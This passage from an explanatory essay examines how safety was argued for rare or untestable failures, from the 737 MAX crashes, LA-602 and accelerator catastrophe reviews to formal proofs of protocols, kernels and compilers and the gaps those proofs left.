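The Boeing 737 MAX is a good case for comparing these explanations because it was a modest revision of a design that had carried passengers since 1968, and it also went through certification. It entered service in May 2017. Two crashes, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killed 346 people. By then the type had made very roughly half a million flights.

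The MAX had larger engines, mounted farther forward than on earlier 737s, and at steep angles they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the tail to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on one sensor, which measured the angle at which the aircraft met the air. On both flights the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

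Downer's explanation fits part of this well. The old 737's excellent record contained no information about MCAS, the new system where the fault lay. Flight tests could not have made up for that, because a few thousand hours without an accident would rule out only failure rates above about one in a thousand hours.

But the MAX also shows that keeping a design stable can create a danger. Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like the older 737 so that airlines would not have to pay for expensive simulator training for their pilots. It added MCAS partly to preserve that similarity, and left it out of the pilots' manuals. MCAS, the feature that caused the crashes, would therefore have made the new aircraft seem safer to anyone who judged it by its likeness to the old one.

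The certification rules already didn't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. Boeing's engineers could rely on one sensor because they had classified an unwanted MCAS movement as a lesser hazard, assuming that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had simulated such movements without the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. A few sessions with the alarms sounding would have been cheap and might well have exposed the mistake, but nobody ran them, just as nobody ran the cheap test needed for the chords of the Quebec Bridge.

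So the crashes are stronger evidence against how Boeing and the regulator carried out the analysis than against analysis itself. They also support Downer's point that an analysis is only as good as the judgments it relies on, which nobody can check to one part in a billion. The assumption about pilots looked reasonable enough to pass, and people examined it only after a crash.

Even then they learned slowly. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that an uncorrected MCAS could cause about 15 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came less than five months after the first, and regulators then grounded the MAX. When the FAA let it fly again in November 2020, MCAS compared two sensors and could no longer push the nose down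 repeatedly.

Two crashes in half a million flights is a terrible record for a modern airliner, many times worse than that of earlier 737s. But that rate, about one in 250,000, is still lower than any test programme could have demonstrated. This suggests that both explanations are partly right. Analysis, redundancy and inherited design probably get a new aircraft to roughly that level even when they go badly wrong, and further improvement comes largely from service experience and crash investigations. That improvement requires many similar machines, and accidents that leave the rest of the fleet available to fix. Downer argues that nuclear reactors lack these conditions, because there are only a few hundred, their designs vary, and a long series of meltdowns is not an acceptable way to learn.

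## What has been done when a failure could not be tried first?

After the second 737 MAX crash, regulators could ground the other aircraft and have Boeing fix them. A few possible failures would leave nobody alive to fix the problem. Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, raised one at a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942. He asked whether a bomb's explosion could heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing energy that would heat more air until the whole atmosphere burned.

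### Could a bomb ignite the air?

Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, went to see Arthur Compton, a leading expert on radiation, to discuss whether an atomic bomb could start a chain reaction in the air. Compton thought this would be "the ultimate catastrophe" and that slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking it, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, thought such a reaction very unlikely. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). The first bomb exploded in the Trinity test in New Mexico in July 1945.

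Emil Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in August 1946 in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602. Their argument may be tidier than the reasoning physicists relied on before Trinity. Teller told a colleague in October 1945 that the physicists' earlier conclusions had rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts".

Burning can spread only if the hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy by radiation, so in LA-602 the three physicists estimated both rates at each temperature.

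When estimating the energy gained, they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other, and even fast ones don't always fuse when they meet. In their most pessimistic version, every pair that touched would fuse. They also assumed that each fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts of energy, the most they expected from any common reaction, and that all of it would heat the air.

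Energy is lost when hot nuclei pass it to the electrons around them, which give off X-rays as they swerve past other nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. A hot region big enough to trap the X-rays would not burn either, because filling it with radiation at the necessary temperature would take far more energy than the fusion could supply.

The three physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". It stayed above one at every temperature but fell as the air got hotter. *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, by Wiescher, quotes them calling this "disquieting". The lowest value was about 1.6, just beyond a temperature of 10 MeV, or about 120 billion degrees.

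A margin of 1.6 would be small even for a bridge, but a bomb would also have to heat enough air to that temperature. The particles released by fusion travel about 57 m through air, so a ball of hot air with a smaller radius would lose much of its energy to its surroundings. A ball with that radius contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, each nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV, so heating the nuclei alone takes 6 × 10³² MeV, or about 23,000 megatons of TNT. The Trinity bomb released about 20 kilotons, less than a millionth of this, and the report allowed for at most about 1% of a fission bomb's energy to heat the air in this way. Wiescher and Langanke put the air temperature in a nuclear explosion at a few million degrees.

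Konopinski, Teller and Marvin still could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning". They also thought that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through its shock and radioactivity. They wanted further work because their argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations.

During the war, physicists at the University of Notre Dame had secretly measured how electrons and radiation carry energy away, and Wiescher reports that their results confirmed Compton's estimates. Measurements of nitrogen fusion had to wait until the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator for them. Alexander Zucker and the other experimenters, who were not told directly why anyone wanted the data, found that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed.

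In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, examined what it would take for a nuclear explosion to ignite the Earth. They found that the oceans would need twenty times as much deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, as they contain, and that even then igniting them would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but it released 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

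The usual explanation is that the designers left out a reaction. The fuel contained lithium-6 and lithium-7. Neutrons turn lithium-6 into tritium, which fuses easily with deuterium. Fast neutrons also make tritium from lithium-7, but the designers supposedly treated lithium-7 as almost inert. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper on unlikely catastrophes, uses this as its example of a good theory applied through too narrow a model.

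Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this explanation false. Modern calculations at Los Alamos, where they work, show that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield, and colleagues at Livermore got similar results with their own programs. Bates and Chadwick suggest that the error may have been in the equations describing how materials behave under extreme pressure and heat, but add that the real reason may never be fully understood.

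Calculations by two laboratories using separate programs are better evidence than the older story, which nobody had tested. But Bates and Chadwick don't print the yields they calculated with and without lithium-7, so outsiders can't check how small its contribution was. The older story was easy to believe because, a few months after the bomb badly exceeded its forecast, physicists found that they had badly underestimated a reaction. A paper published on the day of the test gave a figure for tritium production from lithium-7 that was about a seventh of the modern value, though it covered only one way of producing tritium. By July, Los Alamos had an estimate within 10% of today's.

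If they are right, we know that the Bravo forecast was less than half the true yield, but not which step was unsound.

The designers of Bravo wanted to predict its actual yield, so they had to use realistic values for everything. In LA-602, which dealt with closely related physics, Konopinski, Teller and Marvin needed only a *conservative bound*, a limit that still holds if every uncertain quantity is as unfavourable as it could reasonably be. They could therefore exaggerate the fusion rate without knowing its true value.

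An error in the rate of radiation as large as the error in Bravo's predicted yield would still have eliminated their margin of 1.6. It would have made little difference to the other obstacle, because even Bravo's 15 megatons was about 1,500 times too little to heat the ball of air. For the sake of the people living downwind, the planners should have asked how large the explosion and its fallout could be if all the fuel burned, instead of forecasting the likely yield.

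### Nature's own experiments

Physicists later had to answer a similar question about particle accelerators. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, smashes atomic nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999 the physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned in a published comment that it might produce *strangelets*, small lumps of a hypothetical form of matter. A stable strangelet with a negative charge might convert every nucleus it touched into more of itself, until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but questions about it then spread through the media, as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes.

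Brookhaven commissioned four physicists, including Wilczek, to write *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They considered strangelets, black holes and a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, and concluded that established physical laws "firmly excluded" all three. They also examined evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space.

Cosmic rays have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, some with more energy than any accelerator can produce. If such collisions could destroy a planet, some would already have done so. If nature has already made a million times as many collisions as an accelerator will make in its lifetime, and none has caused a disaster, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the chance that the accelerator will cause one at about three in a million.

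This reasoning treats a cosmic ray as a test of the accelerator, so it needs a similarity law, as Froude's ship models did. The collision energies match, but the debris moves at different speeds. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so the debris flies onward at great speed and may pass through the Earth without reacting. An accelerator collides two beams head-on, so some of the debris may be slow enough to stay on Earth.

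Dar, De Rújula and Heinz dealt with this by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow any strangelets these collisions made, and new stars would then absorb them. If the strangelets were dangerous, those stars would blow up, so the number of exploding stars astronomers see limits how great the danger could be. From this they calculated a risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of running RHIC.

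In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) pointed out ways that strangelets with unlucky properties could escape these limits. The Brookhaven reviewers acknowledged this possibility in a later version and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent also noted that the gaps did not affect the theoretical reasons for thinking that such strangelets don't exist.

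In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another gap. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be left on a destroyed planet to record its loss. This is the same survivorship bias that affects judgments about cathedrals, except that here the observers would be destroyed too. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this bias by using the Earth's age. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² per year.

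For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, people worried mainly about black holes. Physicists expected any black hole it made to evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking's theory predicts, but nobody had ever observed that happening. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore built an argument in three layers in 2008:

1. Several different theories imply that tiny black holes decay quickly.
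2. If they don't decay, those made by cosmic rays should usually carry an electric charge, so the Earth would have stopped them and people would have seen the consequences. A danger special to the LHC would require black holes that can shed their charge but can't evaporate, which is an unlikely combination.
3. If even that is possible, the black holes either grow so slowly that the Earth would reach its natural end first, or grow fast enough to destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars. These very dense stars can stop fast black holes made by cosmic rays, and astronomers see many that have survived for a very long time.

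The LHC Safety Assessment Group's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) also relied on the survival of astronomical bodies and concluded that such black holes "present no conceivable danger".

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues objected to taking such conclusions at face value. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if its argument is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the argument's being sound. The probability that matters to everybody else is

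*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) *P*(not *A*)

where *P*(*X* | *A*) is the probability of *X* if *A* is true.

Suppose that a safety report gives a probability of 10⁻⁹, that one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that the chance of disaster is also one in a thousand if this one does. Then

*P*(*X*) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The total is about a thousand times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the second term. A better calculation that lowered the report's figure to 10⁻¹² would hardly change the total.

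A second argument helps much more. If it is as reliable as the first and its flaws are independent, both fail in only one case in a million, and the total drops to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. But physicists share textbooks and habits, just as Knight and Leveson's students shared blind spots. If the second argument is flawed in a tenth of the cases where the first is, the total is about 10⁻⁷.

Ord and colleagues based the one in a thousand figure partly on how often scientific papers are retracted. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000, and one statistical estimate put the rate at between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues also divide flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The strangelet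 argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one.

Ord and colleagues then applied the formula to the LHC. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and destroying the Earth would kill 6.5 billion, the second term must stay below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified such a low figure and asked for more analysis. CERN went ahead and no disaster followed, but that isn't strong evidence that the LHC was safe, for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom gave.

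### Can anyone supply the numbers?

The figure for *P*(*X* | not *A*) is the weakest part of the calculation. Finding a wrong sign in the strangelet argument doesn't make strangelets more likely. It only returns the reader to what he had reason to believe without that argument, including the theoretical reasons that Kent did not refute. Gwern's observation that flawed proofs usually have true conclusions also suggests a low figure. If the figure is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the worked example falls to 2 × 10⁻⁹, only twice what the report claimed.

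Ord and colleagues admit that they have very little idea what this figure should be for the LHC, so their formula doesn't show that the LHC was dangerous. But it does show that a tiny probability from a single argument can't settle whether the LHC was safe, and it identifies the other numbers that critics and defenders have to argue about.

Physicists have mostly avoided estimating the probability of catastrophe. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), none had published odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, though Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Treating such a figure as the overall probability of disaster would require far more confidence in the argument than anyone can have in human reasoning. Compton told an interviewer years after the war that he would have stopped the bomb project if the risk of destroying the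 world had been above about three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. LA-602 contains no such probability, and it is hard to see how anyone could have derived one from its comparison of two rates.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses risks from AI, defends using rough probabilities. People deciding whether to act often have only imprecise and disputed estimates from expert judgment, and they still have to decide if they refuse to use them.

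Others object that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody can prove that *not* dropping it is safe either, so with no plausible mechanism the two risks cancel out. The reply works for pencils but is less helpful for accelerators, where people can describe a mechanism but disagree about whether to give it any weight.

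They also apply their reasoning to their own method. Even if there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and readers should trust the report's 10⁻⁹, the remaining 10% chance that it is right raises the estimate to about 10⁻⁷.

### What the physicists could rely on

Konopinski, Teller and Marvin could set a conservative bound because they knew which quantities mattered and which direction was dangerous. Two nitrogen nuclei can't fuse more often than they meet, so the fusion rate had an upper limit that nobody had to measure. Szlapka had no such limit at Quebec, because he had no formula for how crooked a real column could be. Anyone facing another system that allows only one attempt, as some people claim superintelligence does, would need to find similar limits.

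The physics of the LHC was less well known, since CERN built the machine partly to look for effects that existing theories didn't cover. Its reviewers could compensate with evidence from nature, because cosmic rays had already caused similar collisions and old stars had survived them. Few new technologies have natural evidence like this.

Independent review was much weaker than the other two supports in these cases. LA-602 stayed secret until 1979, and one of its three authors was Teller, the strongest advocate of building larger bombs. Brookhaven chose its own reviewers, and Mangano worked at CERN. The collider arguments were public, so Kent, Tegmark and Bostrom could find gaps in them, but Tegmark and Bostrom found theirs after the machine had started. Ord and colleagues recommend appointing a second team beforehand to argue that the disaster could happen, and having the two teams repeatedly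 criticise each other's work.

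## What has proof added to software and cryptography?

Security protocols usually get the outside review that LA-602 lacked, because their designers publish them and other experts try to break them. A *protocol* is a fixed series of messages that computers exchange to do something together, such as agree on a secret key. One of the best-known protocols reduces to three short messages, yet 17 years passed before anyone published a way for a dishonest user to exploit it.

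### Three messages

*Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (Needham and Schroeder, 1978) proposed a way for two users of a network to confirm each other's identity. The method relies on *public-key encryption*. Anybody can encrypt a message to Alice with her public key, but only Alice can decrypt it, because only she has the matching secret key. Users also make up *nonces*, random numbers that they use once.

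Suppose that Alice wants to talk to Bob, and that each already knows the other's public key:

1. Alice sends Bob her name and a nonce, encrypted for Bob.
2. Bob sends back Alice's nonce and one of his own, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice sends back Bob's nonce, encrypted for Bob.

Only Bob can read the opening message, so when Alice gets her nonce back, she seems entitled to conclude that Bob is there. Bob can reason the same way about Alice when he gets his. Needham and Schroeder also suggested numbering later messages from the two nonces, so that an outsider forging a message wouldn't know which number to use. They assumed that an intruder could copy, alter, replay or invent anything on the network.

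In 1995 Gavin Lowe of Oxford published an attack that breaks no encryption. Mallory is a legitimate but dishonest user, and Alice happens to start a session with him:

1. Alice sends Mallory her name and a nonce, encrypted for Mallory.
2. Mallory decrypts them, encrypts them again for Bob, and sends them to Bob as if he were Alice.
3. Bob replies with both nonces, encrypted for Alice. Mallory can't read this reply, but he passes it on to Alice as his own.
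4. Alice finds her nonce in it, as she expected, and sends the other nonce back to Mallory, encrypted for him.
5. Mallory decrypts it and sends it to Bob.

Bob now believes he is talking to Alice, who has never contacted him. Mallory knows both nonces, so he can number his forged messages correctly. If Bob is a bank, he may follow Mallory's instructions to move Alice's money.

Bob was right that only Alice could have decrypted his nonce, but he wrongly concluded that she had done so in a session with him. In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe repaired the protocol by adding Bob's name to the second message. Alice expects a reply from Mallory, so she stops when she sees Bob's name.

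Needham and Schroeder understood this kind of danger. For another protocol in the same paper, they explained that a server's reply to Alice had to name the person she wanted to reach, because otherwise an intruder could substitute somebody else. They didn't apply the same reasoning to Bob's reply. They ended the paper by warning that such protocols are "prone to extremely subtle errors that are unlikely to be detected in normal operation".

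One could argue in their defense that they designed the protocol for users who wanted to communicate securely, and Mallory did not. Their paper doesn't make clear whether they meant to cover him. Anyone who builds a formal model of the protocol has to decide what the intruder can do, including whether he can have an account.

Formal arguments can also be wrong. In 1989 Needham and two colleagues published a logic for analysing such protocols, and Lowe says their paper contains an incorrect proof of this protocol.

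### From one session to any number

Lowe described Alice, Bob and the intruder in a notation that the computer scientist Tony Hoare had invented for programs that exchange messages. He gave the intruder every power he thought a real one might have. Then he used FDR, a *model checker*, which searches every sequence of events a model allows, to check whether Bob could complete a session with Alice that she had not begun. FDR found the attack, and it found none on the repaired protocol. Such checks typically took less than two minutes.

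But the model contained only one Alice and one Bob, each with a single nonce. A real network has many users running many sessions at once, and Mallory might combine what he learned from several of them. Lowe therefore proved by hand that if an attack existed on a network of any size, one would also exist in the small model. To pass as Alice, for example, Mallory has to return Bob's nonce, and he can learn it only by getting Alice to decrypt it in one other session, so more sessions don't help him.

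The theorem works as a similarity law, like Froude's law for ships, but it is exact for every network that satisfies Lowe's assumptions.

Lowe assumed that the intruder can't guess or steal a secret key, or cut an encrypted message into pieces that are still usable. Some common ways of encrypting long messages do allow such cutting, and Lowe warns that his proof does not apply to them. People who analyse protocols usually assume perfect encryption. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, justifies this by saying that no protocol could be secure otherwise, and that the aim is to find attacks that get round the encryption. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) proved the repaired protocol secure without assuming perfect encryption, as long as its encryption meets standard definitions of security.

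### Chord

Chord's designers claimed more than Needham and Schroeder had. Chord, published in 2001, lets a large group of computers share files without a central server. It arranges them in a ring, and each computer keeps a list of the next few, which it repairs as others join, leave or crash. The designers advertised "provable correctness", meaning that once the changes stopped, the ring would eventually mend itself and every computer could reach every other. Their paper became one of the most cited in computer science and won a test-of-time award in 2011.

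The usual way to prove such a claim is to find an *invariant*, a property that is true at the start and stays true after every step the system can take. A companion paper on Chord listed seven properties as invariants. Pamela Zave, of AT&T's research laboratories, described Chord in a modelling language called Alloy and used its analyser to check small networks exhaustively. Zave (2016) reports in *Reasoning about Identifier Spaces* that none of the seven was an invariant, and that the ring could break in ways it could never repair.

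One of the simplest failures she found can occur when a Chord network is just starting. The network begins with a single computer, say number 48, whose list contains only itself. Suppose that each list has two places, the second as a backup, and that computers 62 and 37 join. Each puts 48 in both places. If 48 then crashes, 62 and 37 cannot find each other.

Zave's version starts with more computers than a list has places. A typical list has two to five places, so three to six established computers can protect a ring of millions. She took a long time to find an invariant that worked. In *How to Make Chord Correct* (2015), Zave still had to assume that a few computers never leave, but she removed this assumption a year later.

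Like Lowe, she had to extend her results from small models to large ones. The Alloy analyser could check rings with up to nine possible computers. Raising the limit from five to six exposed many new faults in her drafts, but raising it further exposed none. She took this as a sign that nine was more than enough. The trend alone couldn't rule out a fault that required twelve computers, but she also wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical prose that covers rings of any size. She used the analyser to guard against mistakes in the proof, and says that without it she would have wasted too much time trying to prove things that were false.

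Critics replied that Chord's flaws were either so obvious that every programmer fixed them or too unlikely to matter. Zave answers that at least one published implementation still contained some of them, and that nobody can calculate how likely they are without knowing each implementation's timing. Users reported that Chord systems were unreliable, but nobody determined how much of that unreliability came from the design. So Chord is good evidence that expert designers can be wrong about what they have proved, but only weak evidence of how much harm such mistakes do. Engineers at Amazon found the Chord example persuasive enough to start using formal methods on their own systems.

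### A kernel and half a metre of proof

Lowe and Zave checked designs. A programmer can still introduce mistakes when turning a correct design into code, so other researchers have tried to prove properties of the code itself.

The best-known result is a proof about seL4, an operating-system *kernel*. A kernel controls the computer's memory and decides what every other program may do, so a fault in it can undermine all of them. Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group that built seL4, says it has 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code. The original proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was 200,000 lines long.

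The researchers first wrote a specification of what the kernel should do. They then proved that the C code *refines* the specification, which means that the code never does anything the specification doesn't allow. A computer checked every line of the proof. The proof uses a relation *R* that matches states of the specification with states of the code. The researchers showed that whenever a specification state *σ* matches a code state *s*, and the code can step from *s* to *s′*, the specification allows a step from *σ* to some *σ′* that matches *s′*. If the two match at the start, they match after one step, therefore after two, and so on for any number, so the proof covers every run, which no amount of testing could do.

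According to Klein (2009), designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years and the proof took about 20, though 9 of those went into tools and methods that others can reuse. He expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6 person-years. For comparison, he cited a common rule of thumb that conventional certification to a high security standard costs $10,000 a line, or $87 million for seL4.

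Before the researchers began proving the C code, students using the kernel in several projects and engineers starting to adapt it to another processor had found 16 defects. The proof exposed another 144. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of proof, because student projects are not a serious test campaign, but using the kernel had revealed only a tenth of the known defects. Earlier, while checking the design, the researchers had also made about 500 changes to the specifications, about half of them related to bugs.

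Klein concedes that a cynic could say the proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. He replies that the specification is easier to reason about and is a third the size of the code when both are in the same notation. The participant in the 2019 thread hoped that a formal definition of "beneficial" would have the same advantage.

The seL4 project says on its website that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. This is less surprising than it sounds, because such a defect is a departure from the specification, which the theorem rules out. A bad decision in the specification wouldn't count. The project's record on unverified code is more informative. Over the same period, it found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and the compiler. It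 also found defects in unverified versions of seL4, even mature ones. Because the same community worked on the verified and unverified code, this is about as close to a controlled comparison as software engineering offers. It is not quite fair, because the unverified versions include features, such as running on several processor cores at once, that are hard to prove correct partly because they are hard to get right.

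### Random programs

The 2009 seL4 proof had a serious gap because it stopped at the C code and relied on the *compiler*, the program that translates C into instructions for the processor. Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, and described it in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output. If two compilers agreed and a third differed, the third was probably wrong.

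"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to more than 325 bug reports. Every compiler tested, including those used for safety-critical equipment, could be made to crash and sometimes translated a correct program into a wrong one without warning. A bug in one version of GCC, a compiler widely used on Linux, made compiled code treat 1 as greater than 255.

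One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had produced a machine-checked proof that most of its stages preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found wrong translations in CompCert, but only in parts the proof didn't cover. In every other compiler, Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster. They spent about six years of processor time looking for such bugs in CompCert and found none.

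This is stronger evidence for proof than seL4's record, because the testers were outsiders with no stake in CompCert. They could still have missed bugs. Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes as one another, and if every compiler writer misread the C standard in the same way, the error would not show up when the outputs were compared. John Regehr, one of the four researchers behind Csmith, later tested CompCert again, and he notes that its proof also depends on the formal descriptions of C and the processor being right.

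Testing also improved compilers that had not been proved correct. Developers fixed most of the bugs reported in GCC and LLVM, and by 2019 LLVM could compile a million Csmith programs in a night without exposing a fault. It is unclear how much this shows about LLVM's reliability, because Csmith generates only limited kinds of programs, and the bugs that remain after years of fixes tend to be ones those programs rarely trigger.

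*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a later proof that seL4's processor instructions do what its C code means. The versions of seL4 that this proof covers no longer depend on a correct compiler.

### Bugs at the edges

CompCert's bugs were all in places the proof didn't cover. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found the same pattern in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several computers and have machine-checked proofs. Of the 16 bugs found, 11 were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, 3 in the verification tools, and 2 in the specifications.

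In Verdi, for example, the connecting code assumed that a client's request would always arrive in one piece. Networks often split messages, and when that happened the server crashed. Chapar's servers sent each other updates by a method that can duplicate or lose them, but its developers had proved the algorithm correct only for a reliable network. An old update that arrived twice could overwrite a newer one. One of the bugs in the tools could make IronFleet's checker accept an incorrect program.

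Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no mistakes in the protocols, which are hard to get right. Mature systems without proofs had many such mistakes. The 16 bugs they did find were concentrated in a few hundred lines of code, so they built a tool that tests only those parts, and it detects 13 of the bugs. An engineer who has a proof therefore knows where to test. The three systems were prototypes, though, and their developers might have caught the crashes before selling the systems.

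Derek Jones, a software researcher, objected to the comparison with ordinary systems. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), a post to an engineers' mailing list, he argued that the right question is which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. The objection applies to seL4 too, because nobody gave a second team 20 person-years to test and review the same kernel. Nobody knows how many of the 144 defects that team would have found. It would probably have found most of them, since the defects in the C code were not deep, but it couldn't have known whether any were left.

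A gap around a proof can matter in practice, as it did for Wi-Fi's *four-way handshake*, which a phone and a router use to agree on a fresh key. In 2005 researchers at Stanford proved that the key stays secret and that each side can be sure of the other's identity. In 2017 the Belgian researchers Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that encrypted Wi-Fi traffic could still be read.

The phone installs the key when it receives the router's third message, which it acknowledges with the fourth. If the acknowledgement is lost, the router sends the third message again. Many phones then installed the same key a second time and reset the counter that numbers their packets, so an attacker could force this reset by blocking the acknowledgement.

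The reset is dangerous because the phone encrypts a packet by combining it with a stream of bits that depends only on the key and the counter. If *P*₁ and *P*₂ are two packets, *K* is the stream, and ⊕ means that bits combine to 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ, the phone sends

*C*₁ = *P*₁ ⊕ *K* and *C*₂ = *P*₂ ⊕ *K*

The counter should make *K* different for each packet. After the counter resets, *K* repeats, and then *C*₁ ⊕ *C*₂ = *P*₁ ⊕ *P*₂ because the two copies of *K* cancel. Much network traffic is predictable, so an attacker who can guess *P*₁ can calculate *P*₂.

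The attacker never learns the key or deceives anyone about identity, so both properties proved in 2005 remain true. The proof did not cover when a phone installs the key or what happens to the counter if the phone installs it twice. The handshake met its specification, but the specification left out something people needed. Manufacturers fixed the flaw by having devices refuse to reinstall a key already in use.

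### What does "provably secure" mean?

In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, first circulated in 2004, the mathematicians and cryptographers Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes criticised how their colleagues used the word "proof".

Nobody can prove outright that the usual methods of public-key encryption are secure. Cryptographers instead prove a *reduction*, which shows that anyone who could break a method could also solve some famous problem, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. People have long tried and failed to solve that problem efficiently, so cryptographers infer that breaking the method is hard too. This inference rests partly on a theorem and partly on the empirical evidence of those failed attempts.

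Koblitz and Menezes complained that a reduction can be too weak to support the claims people base on it. Suppose an attack that takes *T* steps can be turned into a way to factor a certain number in 2⁴⁰ × *T* steps, and the best known way to factor that number takes 2⁸⁰ steps. The theorem then implies only that an attack needs at least 2⁴⁰ steps, or about a trillion, which a computer running a billion steps a second could do in 18 minutes. Users could choose a larger number to compensate, but designers often cited the theorem and kept the smaller one.

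Koblitz and Menezes also pointed out that published proofs can be wrong. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published an encryption method called OAEP with a security proof. People took the proof to cover attackers who can get other messages decrypted, and industry adopted OAEP in its standards. In 2001 Victor Shoup showed that the proof didn't cover such attackers. Other cryptographers soon proved that the version in common use was secure against them, but with a weaker reduction.

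Koblitz and Menezes had questioned how relevant theorems and proofs are to cryptography. Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist, replied in 2006 with the essay *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, in which he wrote that it felt ridiculous to have to answer such a claim. Defenders of security proofs generally argue that a reduction covers every attacker within the stated model, including those using methods nobody has thought of, whereas a designer without one can only say that the attacks tried so far have failed.

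The history of OAEP supports the defenders at least as much as the critics. Shoup could find the gap because Bellare and Rogaway had written their argument precisely enough to be checked, and the method itself survived. Koblitz and Menezes are right about the weak reductions, but a user can deal with that problem by putting numbers into the theorem. The Wi-Fi attack is harder to guard against this way because the missing behaviour appears nowhere in the theorem.

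### Reliable without proof

Most software has no proof of any kind, yet people rely on it every day. Tony Hoare found this puzzling enough to write a 1996 paper called *How did software get so reliable without proof?* He had spent much of his own career on proof. In 1969 he published a logic for proving programs correct that researchers still use, and he also invented the notation Lowe used to describe Alice and Bob.

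Hoare recalled that researchers had once expected large programs to become hopelessly unreliable. That hadn't happened, and only a few deaths had been traced to software errors. He credited practices familiar to other engineers. Programmers reviewed each other's designs and code under strict management, chose tests to expose likely faults, and kept removing errors from products already in use. They also programmed defensively, adding checks that should never be needed. Telephone exchanges, for instance, ran routines that found and repaired inconsistent data before a call was lost.

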